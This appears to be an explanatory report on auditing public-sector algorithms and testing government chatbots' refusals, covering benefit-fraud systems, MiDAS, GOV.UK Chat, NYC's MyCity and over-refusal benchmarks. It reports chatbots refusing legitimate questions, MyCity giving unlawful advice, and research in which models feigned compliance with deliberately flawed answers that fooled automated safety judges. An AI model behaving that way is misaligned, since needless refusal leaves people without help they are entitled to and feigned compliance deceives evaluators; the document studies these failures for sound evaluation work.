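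The cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing this disparity would raise the proportion of selected patients who were Black from 18% to 47%.

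An audit that compared the scores with costs would have found little wrong. The researchers found the problem because they also had diagnoses and test results, which measure illness more directly. They then used the same patients' records to train models on different labels. Black patients made up 14% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost and 27% when it was the number of active chronic conditions, so the choice of label affected who got help.

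New York City's child-welfare model uses a label much closer to actual harm than a court's decision to remove a child. The Administration for Children's Services, which investigates reports of abuse and neglect, has used the model since 2018 to choose cases for extra staff review. According to the American news site Defector, which draws on a 2025 investigation by The Markup, the model calculates a family's score from 279 variables. The developers based the model on cases from 2013 and 2014 that ended in severe harm to a child.

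However, the label covers only severe harm to children. A model trained only on this label has no information about the harm that a needless investigation does to a family. This omission is potentially large, because the agency found almost 80% of its cases unsubstantiated in 2023. In an unsubstantiated case, the agency could not confirm the allegation, but harm may still have occurred.

The model's inputs include a family's earlier contact with the agency, even when the agency found no abuse or neglect, as well as the mother's age, the neighbourhood and how the family manages money. An unfounded report can therefore raise a family's score the next time someone reports them. Richard Wexler, who directs the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform, calls such models self-fulfilling because officials who mistake poverty for neglect are likely to repeat the mistake if the family is still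 poor a year later, which confirms the prediction. This objection is stronger when the model predicts an official's decision, as in Allegheny County, than when it predicts severe harm, although the agency can only record the harm it finds out about.

In an internal audit, the agency found "substantial variation across race/ethnic groups", which it attributes partly to real differences between groups and partly to "some implicit and systemic biases". Defector is strongly critical of the agency but does not give error rates for the model. The agency replies that the model only prioritises cases for staff, and that such models could improve outcomes by directing resources better. Neither account establishes whether the families with low scores were safe, which would require examining a sample of them.

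### Outcomes that nobody sees

A department usually learns the outcome of a recommendation only if an official acts on it, which researchers call the selective labels problem. If the system drafts a suspension and the official follows it, the claimant may protest and the department may discover its mistake. But if the system refuses to draft one, her payment continues and nobody checks whether she was entitled to it.

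In the earlier example of 1,000 drafted suspensions, the system refused 240 and issued 760. The table gave the true number of wrongful drafts in each group, but a real department would not know these numbers. If nobody examines the 240 refused cases, the system could have been right to refuse any share of them, from 0 to 100%. Better modelling cannot narrow that range without a further assumption, because no outcomes exist for those cases.

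The most direct remedy is to re-review a random sample. Suppose experts examine 60 of the 240 refused drafts in full and find that 40 would have led to a wrongful suspension. The estimated share is 40/60, or 67%, with a standard error of √(0.67 × 0.33 / 60), or about six percentage points. Wilson's method, which works better than the simplest formula in small samples, gives a 95% interval of about 54 to 77%. If the auditor repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true share. The system therefore probably protected between 130 and 185 of the 240 people. Accounting for the fact that the sample includes a quarter of all refusals would narrow this range slightly.

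The auditor has to draw the sample at random. If managers choose 60 files that look interesting, or that staff can finish quickly, the result applies only to those files. The auditor should also mix refused and issued drafts so that reviewers don't know which ones the system refused.

The issued drafts need a much larger sample, because only 40 of the 760, about 5%, are wrongful. A random sample of 60 would contain about three. If the reviewers found three, the 95% interval for the wrongful share would run from 1.7% to 13.7%, or 13 to 104 people. Assuming the system had correctly stopped 160 wrongful drafts, its missed-refusal rate could be anywhere from 8% to 39%. A sample of 60 also has about a 4% chance of containing no wrongful drafts, and a careless auditor might then declare the system safe.

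To estimate a rate of about 5% to within two percentage points, the auditor needs roughly 480 cases from a large caseload. To make the margin of error as small relative to the rate as it was for the 60 refused drafts, the auditor needs 2,160 cases. The example has only 760 issued drafts, so the auditor would have to combine several batches.

A sample can be smaller if the auditor reviews a larger share of the cases most likely to be wrongful and weights the results to correct for this. Suppose the auditor reviews 80 of the 160 issued drafts with the highest risk scores, and 60 of the other 600. Reviewers find 15 wrongful drafts in the high-risk group and one in the rest. Each reviewed draft represents two issued drafts in the high-risk group and ten in the rest, so the estimate is 15 × 2 + 1 × 10 = 40 wrongful drafts. The auditor still needs to review a reasonable number of low-scoring drafts,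 because an overconfident model's mistakes would be among them.

Public bodies already carry out random reviews on this scale. DWP has specially trained staff review randomly selected claims to estimate the benefits people miss because they have not reported a change in their circumstances. Its *Background information and methodology note* lists 3,998 Universal Credit claims in the latest exercise. They represent only 0.07% of claimants, but precision depends mainly on the number of cases. A simple random sample of that size would estimate a 5% rate to within about 0.7 percentage points.

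Re-review works well for benefits because suspending a claimant's payment doesn't change whether she was entitled to it. It is harder in child protection. If social workers visit a family and the child comes to no harm, the visit may have prevented harm, or the child may have been safe all along. Experts can judge whether the visit was reasonable on the evidence, but they cannot know what would have happened without it.

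Selective labels can also damage the next version of a model. According to the National Audit Office, DWP feeds the results of caseworkers' reviews back into its advances model. If caseworkers reviewed only high-scoring requests, the model would get no training data on fraud that it had scored as low risk. The random control group that DWP already sends to caseworkers therefore provides training data as well as a comparison.

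### Other remedies and what they assume

**Running the system silently.** To learn what happens in cases that new software would stop, a department can run the software beside its existing practice and hide the output from officials. Suppose the software would refuse 240 of the same 1,000 drafts, and officials suspend 190 of those 240 claimants. The department later finds that 120 of the 190 suspensions were wrongful.

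This remedy depends on officials behaving as they normally would and on the trial cases resembling the ones the software will face later. The department still has no outcome for the 50 claimants whom officials decided not to suspend. The trial also harmed people, since 120 lost money that the software could have protected. A department should therefore agree in advance how much evidence would be enough to end the trial.

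The auditor can report a range for the share of refusals that were right without guessing the unknown outcomes. In the silent trial, at least 120 of the 240 refusals would have been right, and at most 170 if all 50 unknown cases were wrongful. The share is therefore between 50% and 71%, assuming only that the follow-up was correct. If the auditor also assumes that the software does no worse than a lottery on the unknown cases, at least 20% of them are wrongful and the lower limit rises to 54%.

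The same arithmetic applies to a recent British case. Polish Express' *Algorytm niesłusznie odbiera zasiłki. Ciemna strona brytyjskich świadczeń*, a Polish-language summary of reporting by The Guardian, describes an anti-fraud exercise in which the tax authority stopped child benefit for 23,794 parents. One family lost the benefit after a child's epileptic seizure at check-in kept them from flying. By the time of the report, 17,048 of the parents had been found to be entitled and just over 1,100 had not, while more than 5,500 cases were unresolved. On these second-hand figures, the wrongful share was between about 72% and 95%, depending on how many of the unresolved parents were entitled.

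If a lottery assigns cases to officials, each official gets a similar mix, so their decisions can be compared. Suppose a strict team and a lenient team are each randomly assigned 1,000 drafts recommending suspension. The strict team suspends 900 claimants, 130 of them wrongfully, and the lenient team suspends 700, 30 of them wrongfully. The strict team makes 200 more suspensions, including 100 more wrongful ones, so about half of the lenient team's extra refusals were right.

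The auditor can then compare the software's refusals with the lenient team's. The auditor takes the strict team's 900 suspensions, whose outcomes are known, and removes the 200 that the software rates most likely to be wrongful. If only 20 of the remaining 700 are wrongful, the software's refusals have done better than the lenient team's, which left 30 wrongful suspensions.

The comparison is valid only if the lottery really assigns cases at random. If managers send difficult cases to experienced staff, the teams' cases differ from the start. The estimate for the extra 200 suspensions also assumes that the strict team would suspend everyone the lenient team would. The method provides no information about drafts that even the strict team refuses. An experiment that randomises access to the software, such as the field experiment in child protection, measures the software's effect on officials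 instead.

A criterion can also predict harm by relying on a feature that merely occurs alongside the harm. None of these comparisons would reveal this, but matched-pair tests, which use cases that differ in only one respect, can.

### Appeals, complaints and Michigan's re-review

Appeals and complaints are easy to count, but they are a poor measure of harm. People appeal only if they receive the decision, understand it, know they can challenge it and have the time. Those most harmed by losing an income may be the least able to appeal. Nobody appeals against a suspension that the system refused to recommend, so auditors can't use appeals to find needless refusals. Someone who acts on a chatbot's wrong answer may never discover the mistake, and so never complain.

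The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) shows how much an appeal count can miss. Michigan's unemployment agency used this software between October 2013 and August 2015 to identify fraud and impose penalties, in many cases without any staff involvement. The state's later review of the fraud findings included people who had never appealed.

Reversal rates for MiDAS differ because they come from different stages of the state's review of its fraud findings. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported 53,633 fraud findings and an error rate of 93% among those the state had checked. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the state had by then checked 22,427. The state had started with findings made by the computer alone rather than a random sample, so the 93% could not be applied to all 53,633.

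The reversal rate was lower for the later batch of cases, in which staff were involved. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported that the agency had reviewed 14,454 of these cases by May 2017 and reversed 6,872 (47.5%).

*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) gives the final figures for 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed.

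| How the original finding was made | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | 70% |

The percentages imply about 44,000 reversals, and WKAR (2017), a public broadcaster, reported the same total. The state was refunding $20.8 million and had dropped criminal charges against 186 people. The lower reversal rate for cases with an investigator does not prove that investigators prevented errors, because the computer may have referred stronger cases to them.

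Appeals had resolved only 4,955 of the fraud cases from the period, about 7%. Even if every appeal had succeeded, they would have identified only a ninth as many wrongful findings as the re-review did. The agency also reports that administrative law judges reversed or modified 41% of its decisions in the year to September 2016. That figure covers all kinds of decision, so it is not directly comparable, but it would have been far too low as an estimate of the error rate in the fraud cases.

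The criterion failed mainly because it relied on averaged wages. In 72% of the 6,872 reversals reported in May 2017, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. For example, a woman might earn $5,200 in January, lose her job and claim unemployment benefit from February. Averaged over the 13 weeks of the quarter, her wages come to $400 a week, so she would appear to have hidden $400 of earnings in every week of her claim, although she earned nothing in those weeks. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this use of averaged wages. In another 7.5% of reversals, the agency had failed to consider information on file that arrived after its original decision.

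The criterion also failed the coverage check. A fraud finding requires both an overpayment and an attempt to deceive. According to the agency, most of the reversals in the final review involved people who had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. The fraud penalty was wrongful in those cases, but a demand to repay the original benefit might not have been. The 70% is the share of fraud findings that the review reversed, so it should not be read as the share of people who owed nothing.

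Even the number of reversed findings only approximates the number of wrongful ones. The agency reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which employers often failed to do. Some people whose findings were reversed may have concealed earnings. Reversal was still right because the agency lacked adequate evidence against them, but an auditor should record unproven findings separately from those shown to be false. The agency also reviewed its own decisions, and an independent team might have reversed a different number.

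### Universal Credit's Targeted Case Reviews

Britain's Targeted Case Review programme has completed far more reviews than Michigan did, but they address a narrower question. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group at York Law School, found that only 21% of the reviews identify a payment error, according to International Business Times UK. The Lab has studied the programme for two years with an advice and training organisation, as described in Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*. The 21% figure matches the department's own records in DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025), which show errors in 243,600 of the 1,149,940 claims reviewed up to March 2025. The table adds DWP's expectations, which the National Audit Office published.

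| | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews completed | 24,180 | 202,130 | 923,630 |
| Claims found incorrect | 7,630 | 48,180 | 187,800 |
| Share found incorrect | 32% | 24% | 20% |
| Share DWP expected | 34% | 25% | 24% |

The errors include underpayments, so some of the 243,600 claimants were owed money. The other roughly 906,000 reviews found nothing to correct. DWP stresses that the reviews are not fraud investigations, but the yield is still a poor measure of harm because it doesn't include the time, worry or interrupted payments of people whose claims were correct.

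The yield fell as the programme grew. DWP may have started with the claims most likely to be wrong and then had to move on to less suspicious ones, which would lower the yield even if its selection rules were as good as before. Alternatively, errors may have become less common across Universal Credit, where the estimated overpayment rate fell from 12.4% of spending in 2023–24 to 9.7% in 2024–25. The published totals cannot separate these explanations.

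Whether targeting works better than chance has been in dispute for years. Tech Monitor's *DWP’s fraud and error checking AI still displaying signs of bias* describes a parliamentary hearing in 2023, when targeted reviews and random sampling both found errors in about 30% of claims. The MP Jonathan Djanogly asked why DWP was spending so much money if the result was the same as choosing at random. Neil Couling, the official in charge, replied that AI could achieve a higher hit rate and that the service was still learning. By 2024–25, targeted reviews found proportionally fewer errors than the random sample, although DWP disputes the comparison.

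DWP could resolve much of this dispute with data it should already have from the claims it picks at random for Targeted Case Review. If the same staff review the random and targeted claims and apply the same definition of error, the difference in yield would measure the value of targeting, but the management information combines both groups in one total, so the difference can't be calculated from it.

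DWP prefers to measure the reviews' success in money, and a spokesperson told International Business Times UK that they had saved £1.7 billion. That figure depends partly on an estimate of how long each overpayment would have continued if nobody had found it. Like the yield, it doesn't deduct anything for harm to people whose claims were correct.

In November 2026, DWP confirmed a trial of a model to select these reviews. Sarah Healey, the department's permanent secretary, said the trial would follow existing safeguards and equality standards, and that the department would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected. DWP says some of the selection criteria must stay confidential to protect the benefit system.

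The Administrative Fairness Lab objects that earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older, disabled and non-UK claimants. DWP's own analysis of its advances model partly supports this. The department compared how often the model referred each group with how often caseworkers confirmed fraud among those referred. It found that the model over-referred claimants aged 45 and above and non-UK nationals. It could not test for disability because too few claimants had answered its optional equality questionnaire. Age was the only one of the nine characteristics protected by equality law with enough data.

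Ben Spencer, an MP, asked for similar figures in October 2026: how many claims AI had referred for investigation, what proportion were upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. The department replied in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) that it does not use AI or machine learning to refer claims directly for fraud investigation, and it gave no outcome rates. The reply is consistent with its use of the advances model, which refers requests to a caseworker for review.

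A fair test of the new model would use a lottery to decide whether the model, the existing rules or chance selects each claim for review. Staff would not know which method had selected a claim, and would apply the same definition of error to every claim. About 1,700 claims per method would be enough to give DWP an 80% chance of detecting a difference between yields of 20% and 24%.

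## How are language-model assistants in public services tested for refusal?

Refusals are harder to count in an assistant built on a language model than in a model that selects benefit claims for review, which either flags a claim or leaves it alone. The assistant writes free text, so it might decline a question, answer only part of it or answer a different one, and the auditor must decide which responses count as refusals. The auditor also has to write most of the test questions, because few people in a pilot ask for something harmful.

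### What the test questions should include

The first part of a sound test set consists of requests that would lead to harm if the assistant simply complied. Some come from people with bad intentions, such as someone who wants help forging a payslip for a benefit claim. Others come from people who mean no harm. A restaurant owner in New York City who asks what share of the waiters' tips he may keep probably wants to obey the law, which doesn't let him take any. The assistant can refuse the harmful recommendation and still answer his question by telling him so. For each request, the tester should therefore write down the recommendation that must not appear in the response.

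The second part consists of legitimate requests that sound alarming but need an answer, such as how to claim benefits alone after a partner's violence, or what happens to Universal Credit during a prison sentence. Kim and Kumar (2026) write in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* that training a model to be safe often makes it refuse harmless requests too. Researchers usually measure this with harmless but ambiguous prompts that a model may mistake for unsafe ones.

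A public body can find such prompts among its own users' questions. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) used commercial software to score questions about British government services for bias. Three of the ten highest-scoring questions were about discrimination at work. The other seven mentioned age or, more often, a country such as Ukraine, Ireland or Jamaica, and asked for ordinary advice about immigration or welfare. An assistant that refused questions because of these scores would turn away people with questions like these.

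The third part uses questions that the official sources don't cover. According to Which?, GOV.UK Chat declines an easy one, "Who will win the World Cup?" Harder ones are closer to the published guidance. A claimant may ask why her payment stopped, which depends on a record the assistant can't open, or ask about a rule that the government has announced but not yet explained. The tester can also remove the page that covers a question from the assistant's library. The assistant should then say that it has no guidance on the point, and ideally say who would know. If it answers confidently anyway, it is relying on its training or on a page about something else.

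The three parts need separate scores. If each has 100 questions, an assistant that refuses everything gets the first and third parts right and the second wrong, so its pooled score is 67%. Doubling the number of alarming but legitimate questions in the second part would reduce that score to 50%, even if the assistant didn't change. The tester also needs ordinary questions with clear official answers, because an assistant can refuse those too.

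### How a response is scored

The simplest way to detect refusals is to search replies for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't help". This gives the same result every time, but it counts a reply that begins "I'm sorry to hear that your husband has died" as a refusal, even if the rest explains how to claim bereavement benefit. It also misses a reply that politely changes the subject.

Majithia and colleagues sorted responses into six types using a classifier, a small model trained on responses that people had labelled. They counted four types as abstentions: a flat refusal, a rejection of the question's premise, a presentation of opposing views, and an admission that the model does not know. They counted responses with a disclaimer as answers, since official advice often includes disclaimers too. If someone asks how to claim two benefits that nobody can claim together, the right response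 is to correct the mistake, but this scheme may count that correction as an abstention.

The classifier also had to be at least 92.5% confident before a response counted as an abstention. A high threshold reduces false alarms but misses more of the hesitant refusals. Even a low rate of false alarms matters when refusals are rare. Suppose a model refuses 100 of 10,000 questions and the classifier finds 80 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.67% of the other 9,900 responses, it adds 66 false alarms, so 45% of the 146 responses it reports as refusals are answers.

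A tester can instead ask another language model to judge each response. The judge reads both the question and the response, and the tester can tell it how to treat awkward cases. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) told their judge to count a change of topic as a refusal, such as describing the history of explosives when asked how to make a bomb. The verdicts depend on the tester's instructions and may change when the supplier updates the judge.

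Human reviewers can apply a subtle criterion, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another. They also need to know the subject. A reviewer who had never heard of the £100,000 limit on tax-free childcare might have approved the answer that GOV.UK Chat gave Dan Neidle.

Partial refusals are hard to score with any method. Suppose a mother asks how to get unpaid child maintenance and where her former partner now lives. A good assistant explains how to apply for enforcement and declines to look for his address. A phrase search would probably record a refusal, and if a judge must choose between "answered" and "refused", either label would be defensible. The tester can solve this by giving one score for the help the assistant should provide and another for the information it should withhold.

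Plausible but deliberately flawed answers are even harder to classify. Panfilov and colleagues gave more than 80 models clearly harmful requests and the option to refuse, comply or pretend to comply. Many pretended to comply. One model, QwQ-32B, described how to make two chemicals that do not exist. In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to write such fake answers and had eight automated judges assess them. The answers fooled all eight, including two designed to score willingness to comply separately from the accuracy of the answer.

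These mistakes make a model appear less safe than it is, because the judge records a missed refusal when nobody received usable instructions. It would be worse for a public service if a model gave a deliberately flawed answer to a legitimate request that sounded alarming, because the judge might record the answer as helpful and the citizen would act on it. The experiments used only clearly harmful requests, so they don't show how often this happens. Panfilov and colleagues could detect the deception from the models' internal activity, but a public body that rents a model through a supplier's interface usually can't see that activity.

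### CitizenQuery-UK

In February 2026, Majithia and colleagues, who include researchers at the Open Data Institute in London, published CitizenQuery-UK, a benchmark of 22,066 question-and-answer pairs. They collected 2,781 pages from GOV.UK and had a language model write questions that imaginary people of different ages, incomes and levels of education might ask about each page. To make the questions sound natural, they based the style on posts from online forums, mainly Reddit. Three people checked a sample of 100 pairs.

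Seven models were tested on 7,355 of the questions, and four OpenAI models were tested on 500. The table shows the results when the models were given no sample answers first. The factual score runs from 0 to 1.

| Model | Released | Abstentions | Mean factual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.40% | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 0.71% | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 0.16% | 0.85 |
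| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 0.60% | 0.79 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.20% | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-32B | April 2025 | 0.00% | 0.83 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1.37% | 0.75 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | August 2025 | 0.22% | 0.80 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 0.38% | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 0.20% | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 0.80% | 0.82 |

None of these models was released after December 2025. They answered without looking anything up, whereas GOV.UK Chat retrieves the official guidance first, so the benchmark is closer to asking a general chatbot a benefits question without web search.

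The ODI concludes that no advice is better than bad advice, which is reasonable. It also concludes that AI "is not brave enough to say 'I don't know'", but the abstention rates alone don't support this. The researchers generated every question from an official page, so each one has an official answer, and a perfect assistant would never abstain.

Low abstention is a failure only where the answers are wrong, so it has to be read beside the factual scores. To calculate these, software splits the official answer into separate facts and the model's answer into separate claims, and a second language model checks whether the official answer supports each claim. Precision is the share of the model's claims that are supported. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number of official facts, up to a maximum of 1. The score combines the two:

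score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If the official answer has ten facts and nine of the model's ten claims are supported, then precision, recall and the score are all 0.9. That is higher than any model's average in the table. But the one unsupported claim could do as much harm as GOV.UK Chat's mistake about tax-free childcare.

The averages also hide some very poor answers. GPT-5.2 had a median score of 0.96 but a mean of 0.81, so a minority of its answers must have scored far below the rest. Abstaining would have been useful on those questions. The paper doesn't report how many of their worst answers the models withheld, which would be a better test of whether models abstain when they should.

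The true factual scores may be lower than reported. Claude Haiku 4.5 made almost 17 more claims per answer than the official text contained facts. Even with perfect recall, a score of 0.87 requires at least 77% of the claims to be supported. If a typical official answer had ten facts, the model would have made about 27 claims, and about 21 of them would have to match one of those ten. This calculation is only approximate because it combines averages, but it suggests that the checking model, Llama 3.1 8B, was lenient. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model and was also one of the 11 under test. However, Majithia and colleagues report only minor differences between its judgments and those of human reviewers.

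The abstention rates have a similar problem. According to Majithia and colleagues, the classifier wrongly flags about one valid answer in 150, or 0.67%. At that rate it should have produced about 49 false alarms in 7,355 answers. It flagged only 12 answers from Llama 3.3 70B and none from Qwen3-32B, so its error rate must vary between models. The estimate is also imprecise, since one error in 150 answers gives a 95% interval of about 0.1% to 3.7%. Within that range, every abstention in the table could be a false alarm. The paper describes a human check of 100 outputs but doesn't explain how that led to a rate of one in 150, or report how many real abstentions the classifier missed.

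CitizenQuery-UK contains no harmful requests that an assistant must refuse, so it cannot measure how often an assistant fails to refuse them. It also has few questions best answered with a referral, because the researchers adjusted their instructions to stop the official answers from deferring unnecessarily to other authorities. An auditor could use it as a source of ordinary questions but would have to add the three parts described above.

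### GOV.UK Chat before its launch

The Government Digital Service built its first prototype of GOV.UK Chat in July 2023. Before the launch in May 2026, it judged each new version on six criteria: whether answers follow the guidance, whether they are relevant, accurate and complete, and whether the chatbot performs consistently and avoids inappropriate content. The relevance criterion includes correctly handling questions outside the chatbot's scope.

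In automated tests, another language model judged the chatbot's answers against ideal answers. Specialists from several departments also reviewed real conversations. The Government Digital Service worked with the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, on red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The government told the House of Lords that Anthropic, which supplies the chatbot's language model, had helped with the safeguards and the red teaming (Lloyd, 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*).

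Many refusals begin in the question router, which uses the language model to classify each message and then chooses how to respond. The categories include greetings, requests for advice and questions that GOV.UK content can answer. *GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in October 2025, says that the team measured precision and recall for this kind of classification. Applied to refusals, recall would be the share of questions the chatbot should not answer that it refused, and precision would be the share of its refusals that were correct. The record gives neither figure, and the test questions are not public.

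Before the model runs, a fixed rule rejects any question that contains an email address, a phone number or a payment card number. This protects personal data, but it would also reject a question from someone who pastes in the sender's address from a suspicious email and asks whether the email really came from the tax authority. A test set should include that question among the legitimate requests.

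The chatbot's accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest measurement to 90% in the latest, according to the Government Digital Service. Staff reviewed 1,084 questions and answers in the first pilot, on the web, and the answers to 1,338 in-scope questions in the second, in the app. The chatbot answers 88% of in-scope questions and leaves 12% unanswered. If the 90% applies only to the answers it gives, about 79% of in-scope questions receive an accurate answer and 9% receive a flawed one.

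The published results don't show how many legitimate questions the safeguards stopped, or how often the chatbot gave advice when it should have declined. It is supposed to avoid direct financial or legal advice, but Neidle told The Times that it "gives the impression it provides advice", according to LBC. When he asked about tax on two MacBooks he had sold for £1,300, the chatbot said the tax depended on whether the profit was subject to capital gains tax. Neidle called this stupid, because a MacBook is not subject to that tax.

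After a quiet release in March 2026, the chatbot handled more than 15,000 questions before its official launch. The Government Digital Service says it performed as well as in the recent pilot. If all of those questions were within its scope, roughly 1,300 would have received an incomplete or wrong answer.

### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in 2023 as part of MyCity, its programme to bring public services together online. Journalists tested it in 2024. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), the chatbot told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips and landlords that they could discriminate against tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a form of rent assistance. It also told businesses that they could refuse cash, which city law forbids. People might well ask about these things in ordinary use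 and follow the advice, so a test that used only hostile prompts could have missed all three errors.

The city then added disclaimers, improved some answers and appeared to restrict the questions that the chatbot would answer. By 2025 the chatbot was refusing too many questions. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) describes the agency's own analysis of 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered. The chatbot left 23 of them unanswered, including five about childcare services. It sometimes replied that it could discuss only city government, even when the question was about just that, such as how to get a business licence or cash assistance.

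When the auditors asked the same question about business waste twice, the chatbot first said it had no information, then gave a detailed answer. Small changes in wording also affected its replies. A tester therefore has to ask each question several times. An assistant that refuses a harmful request 90% of the time still has a 59% chance of passing five independent trials in a row.

The city's technology agency said that the chatbot was more than 95% accurate, based on dividing the accurate responses by the number of prompts in its records. The auditors instead divided by the number of questions people asked and got weekly rates of 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025. Of the 70 people who rated an answer in July and August, 50 were dissatisfied. The auditors reported this as 71%, while the agency divided negative ratings by all responses and got about 2%. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of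 how many users were dissatisfied, because people who leave a rating may be unusually unhappy and the agency's method counts everyone who left no rating as satisfied.

The auditors recommended structured red teaming to look for inaccurate and inconsistent responses. The agency replied that it already did this and provided a one-page summary of a test from 2023. The auditors found too little detail in the summary to tell whether the test had covered those faults.

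Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who called the chatbot "functionally unusable", announced in January 2026 that he would close it to save money. The Markup reported on 4 February that the city had taken it down, and City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) confirmed in July that it was gone.

### Refusals coded outside the model

A developer can avoid some of this inconsistency by not letting the language model decide when to refuse. Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, did this in a tool that suggests diagnoses to health workers in Uganda. It runs on an ordinary laptop with no internet connection. Its small language model would normally answer a question about the dose of an antibiotic for a newborn, where a wrong number could kill the child, even if its instructions told it not to.

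Aletheia therefore checks the health worker's text with ordinary code before the model receives it. The code refuses five kinds of request: children's and weight-based doses, doses of controlled or sedative drugs, other drug doses, prescriptions and lethal doses. It looks for both a word that indicates a request and a word that indicates a hazard. A note that a patient received 500 mg of an antibiotic passes because it mentions a dose but contains no request.

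A refusal in code is predictable, like any fixed rule, and Walusimbi and colleagues claim that it also stays the same when someone replaces the model. This would be useful to a public body that changes models often, because tests of a model's own refusals go out of date with each change. But the code can also repeat the same mistake. For example, a message with a misspelt drug name or an unusual phrase might lack one of the two signals. The check also applies only to the health worker's text, so by itself it would not stop the model from including a dose in its treatment suggestions.

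The researchers tested the check on 21 requests that they had held back during development. It refused nine and passed 12, with no error in either direction. This is less reassuring than it sounds. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

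The bound is 28% for the nine requests that the check had to refuse and 22% for the 12 legitimate requests. A check that missed 28% of the requests it had to refuse would still have about a one in 20 chance of catching all nine.

| Tests without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 9 | 28% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Showing that an error rate is below 1% takes 299 tests without a failure. Missed and needless refusals need separate tests, so showing this for both takes 299 requests that the system should refuse and 299 that it should not. If one test in a group fails, the auditor must expand that group to 473 tests with no further failures. A department should set the number of tests in advance, because a tester who keeps adding questions until the result looks good will eventually get a good result by luck.

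The calculation also assumes that the test requests are a random sample of those the system will receive. Developers who write both the rules and the test questions tend to use the same vocabulary in each, which makes the test too easy. Two of the researchers behind Aletheia direct the company that plans to sell it, so an independent test would be more convincing. They plan a larger study of the whole tool with at least 500 patient cases, run independently of the development team.

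Applying the formula to the 508 blocked attempts to trick GOV.UK Chat during its pilots gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the success rate. The real uncertainty is greater because one user may have tried the same trick many times, and those attempts are not independent. The count would also miss any successful attempt that nobody recognised. DSIT reports that the AI Security Institute's assessment and a separate security check found the chatbot resilient overall, but acknowledges that neither could guarantee that every future attempt would fail.

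## Do refusals follow harm or the surface of a case?

A system can refuse every harmful case in a test by reacting to surface features that tend to accompany harm, such as a word, a format, a language or a claimant's nationality. Most tests can't expose this problem because their harmful cases look harmful. The harmful requests mention forged payslips and stolen identities, while the harmless ones are about office hours, so a system that responds only to the wording gets a perfect score.

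Tests of drafted decisions have the same weakness. If every wrongful draft in a test contains the word "hospital" and no sound draft does, a refusal step that reacts only to that word would pass.

### Crossing harm with surface

To separate the two, an auditor needs some cases in which harm and surface disagree. For drafted suspensions, this means four kinds of file.

| | File contains "hospital" | File does not |
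|---|---|---|
| Suspension would be wrongful | The claimant is in hospital and could not reply | The claimant is at home, too ill to reply |
| Suspension would be sound | The claimant hid her wages from a hospital laundry | The claimant hid her wages from a hotel laundry |

A good refusal step blocks only the two drafts in the top row, whereas one triggered by the word blocks both drafts in the left-hand column.

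For a language-model assistant, the surface feature to test is often alarming wording. Suppose an assistant refuses the following shares of requests (the figures are invented).

| | Alarming wording | Plain wording |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95% | 80% |
| Harmless | 30% | 2% |

Harm raises the refusal rate by 65 points when the wording is alarming (95 − 30) and by 78 points when it is plain (80 − 2), an average harm effect of 71.5 points. Alarming wording raises the rate by 15 points for harmful requests (95 − 80) and by 28 points for harmless ones (30 − 2), an average surface effect of 21.5 points. With 100 requests in each of the four groups, both averages would have a 95% margin of error of about 6.5 points.

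An ordinary test contains only the top-left and bottom-right cells. The refusal rates in those cells are 95% and 2%, and the 93-point difference is the sum of the two effects. The test can't separate them. An assistant that responded only to alarming wording might refuse 95% of all alarming requests and 2% of all plain ones, which would give the same test result even though its harm effect was zero.

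The auditor should publish all four rates as well as the averages, because the two surface effects hurt different people. The assistant lets some harmful requests through because they sound ordinary (the 15 points) and turns away some people with legitimate questions (the 28 points).

### XSTest, OR-Bench and needless refusal

Researchers first studied harmless requests that sound alarming. *XSTest* (2023) contains 250 safe prompts that models should answer and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. One version of Llama 2 dismissed the question of how to blow up a balloon as "not meaningful". *XSTest* attributes such failures to lexical overfitting, in which a model is too sensitive to particular words and phrases.

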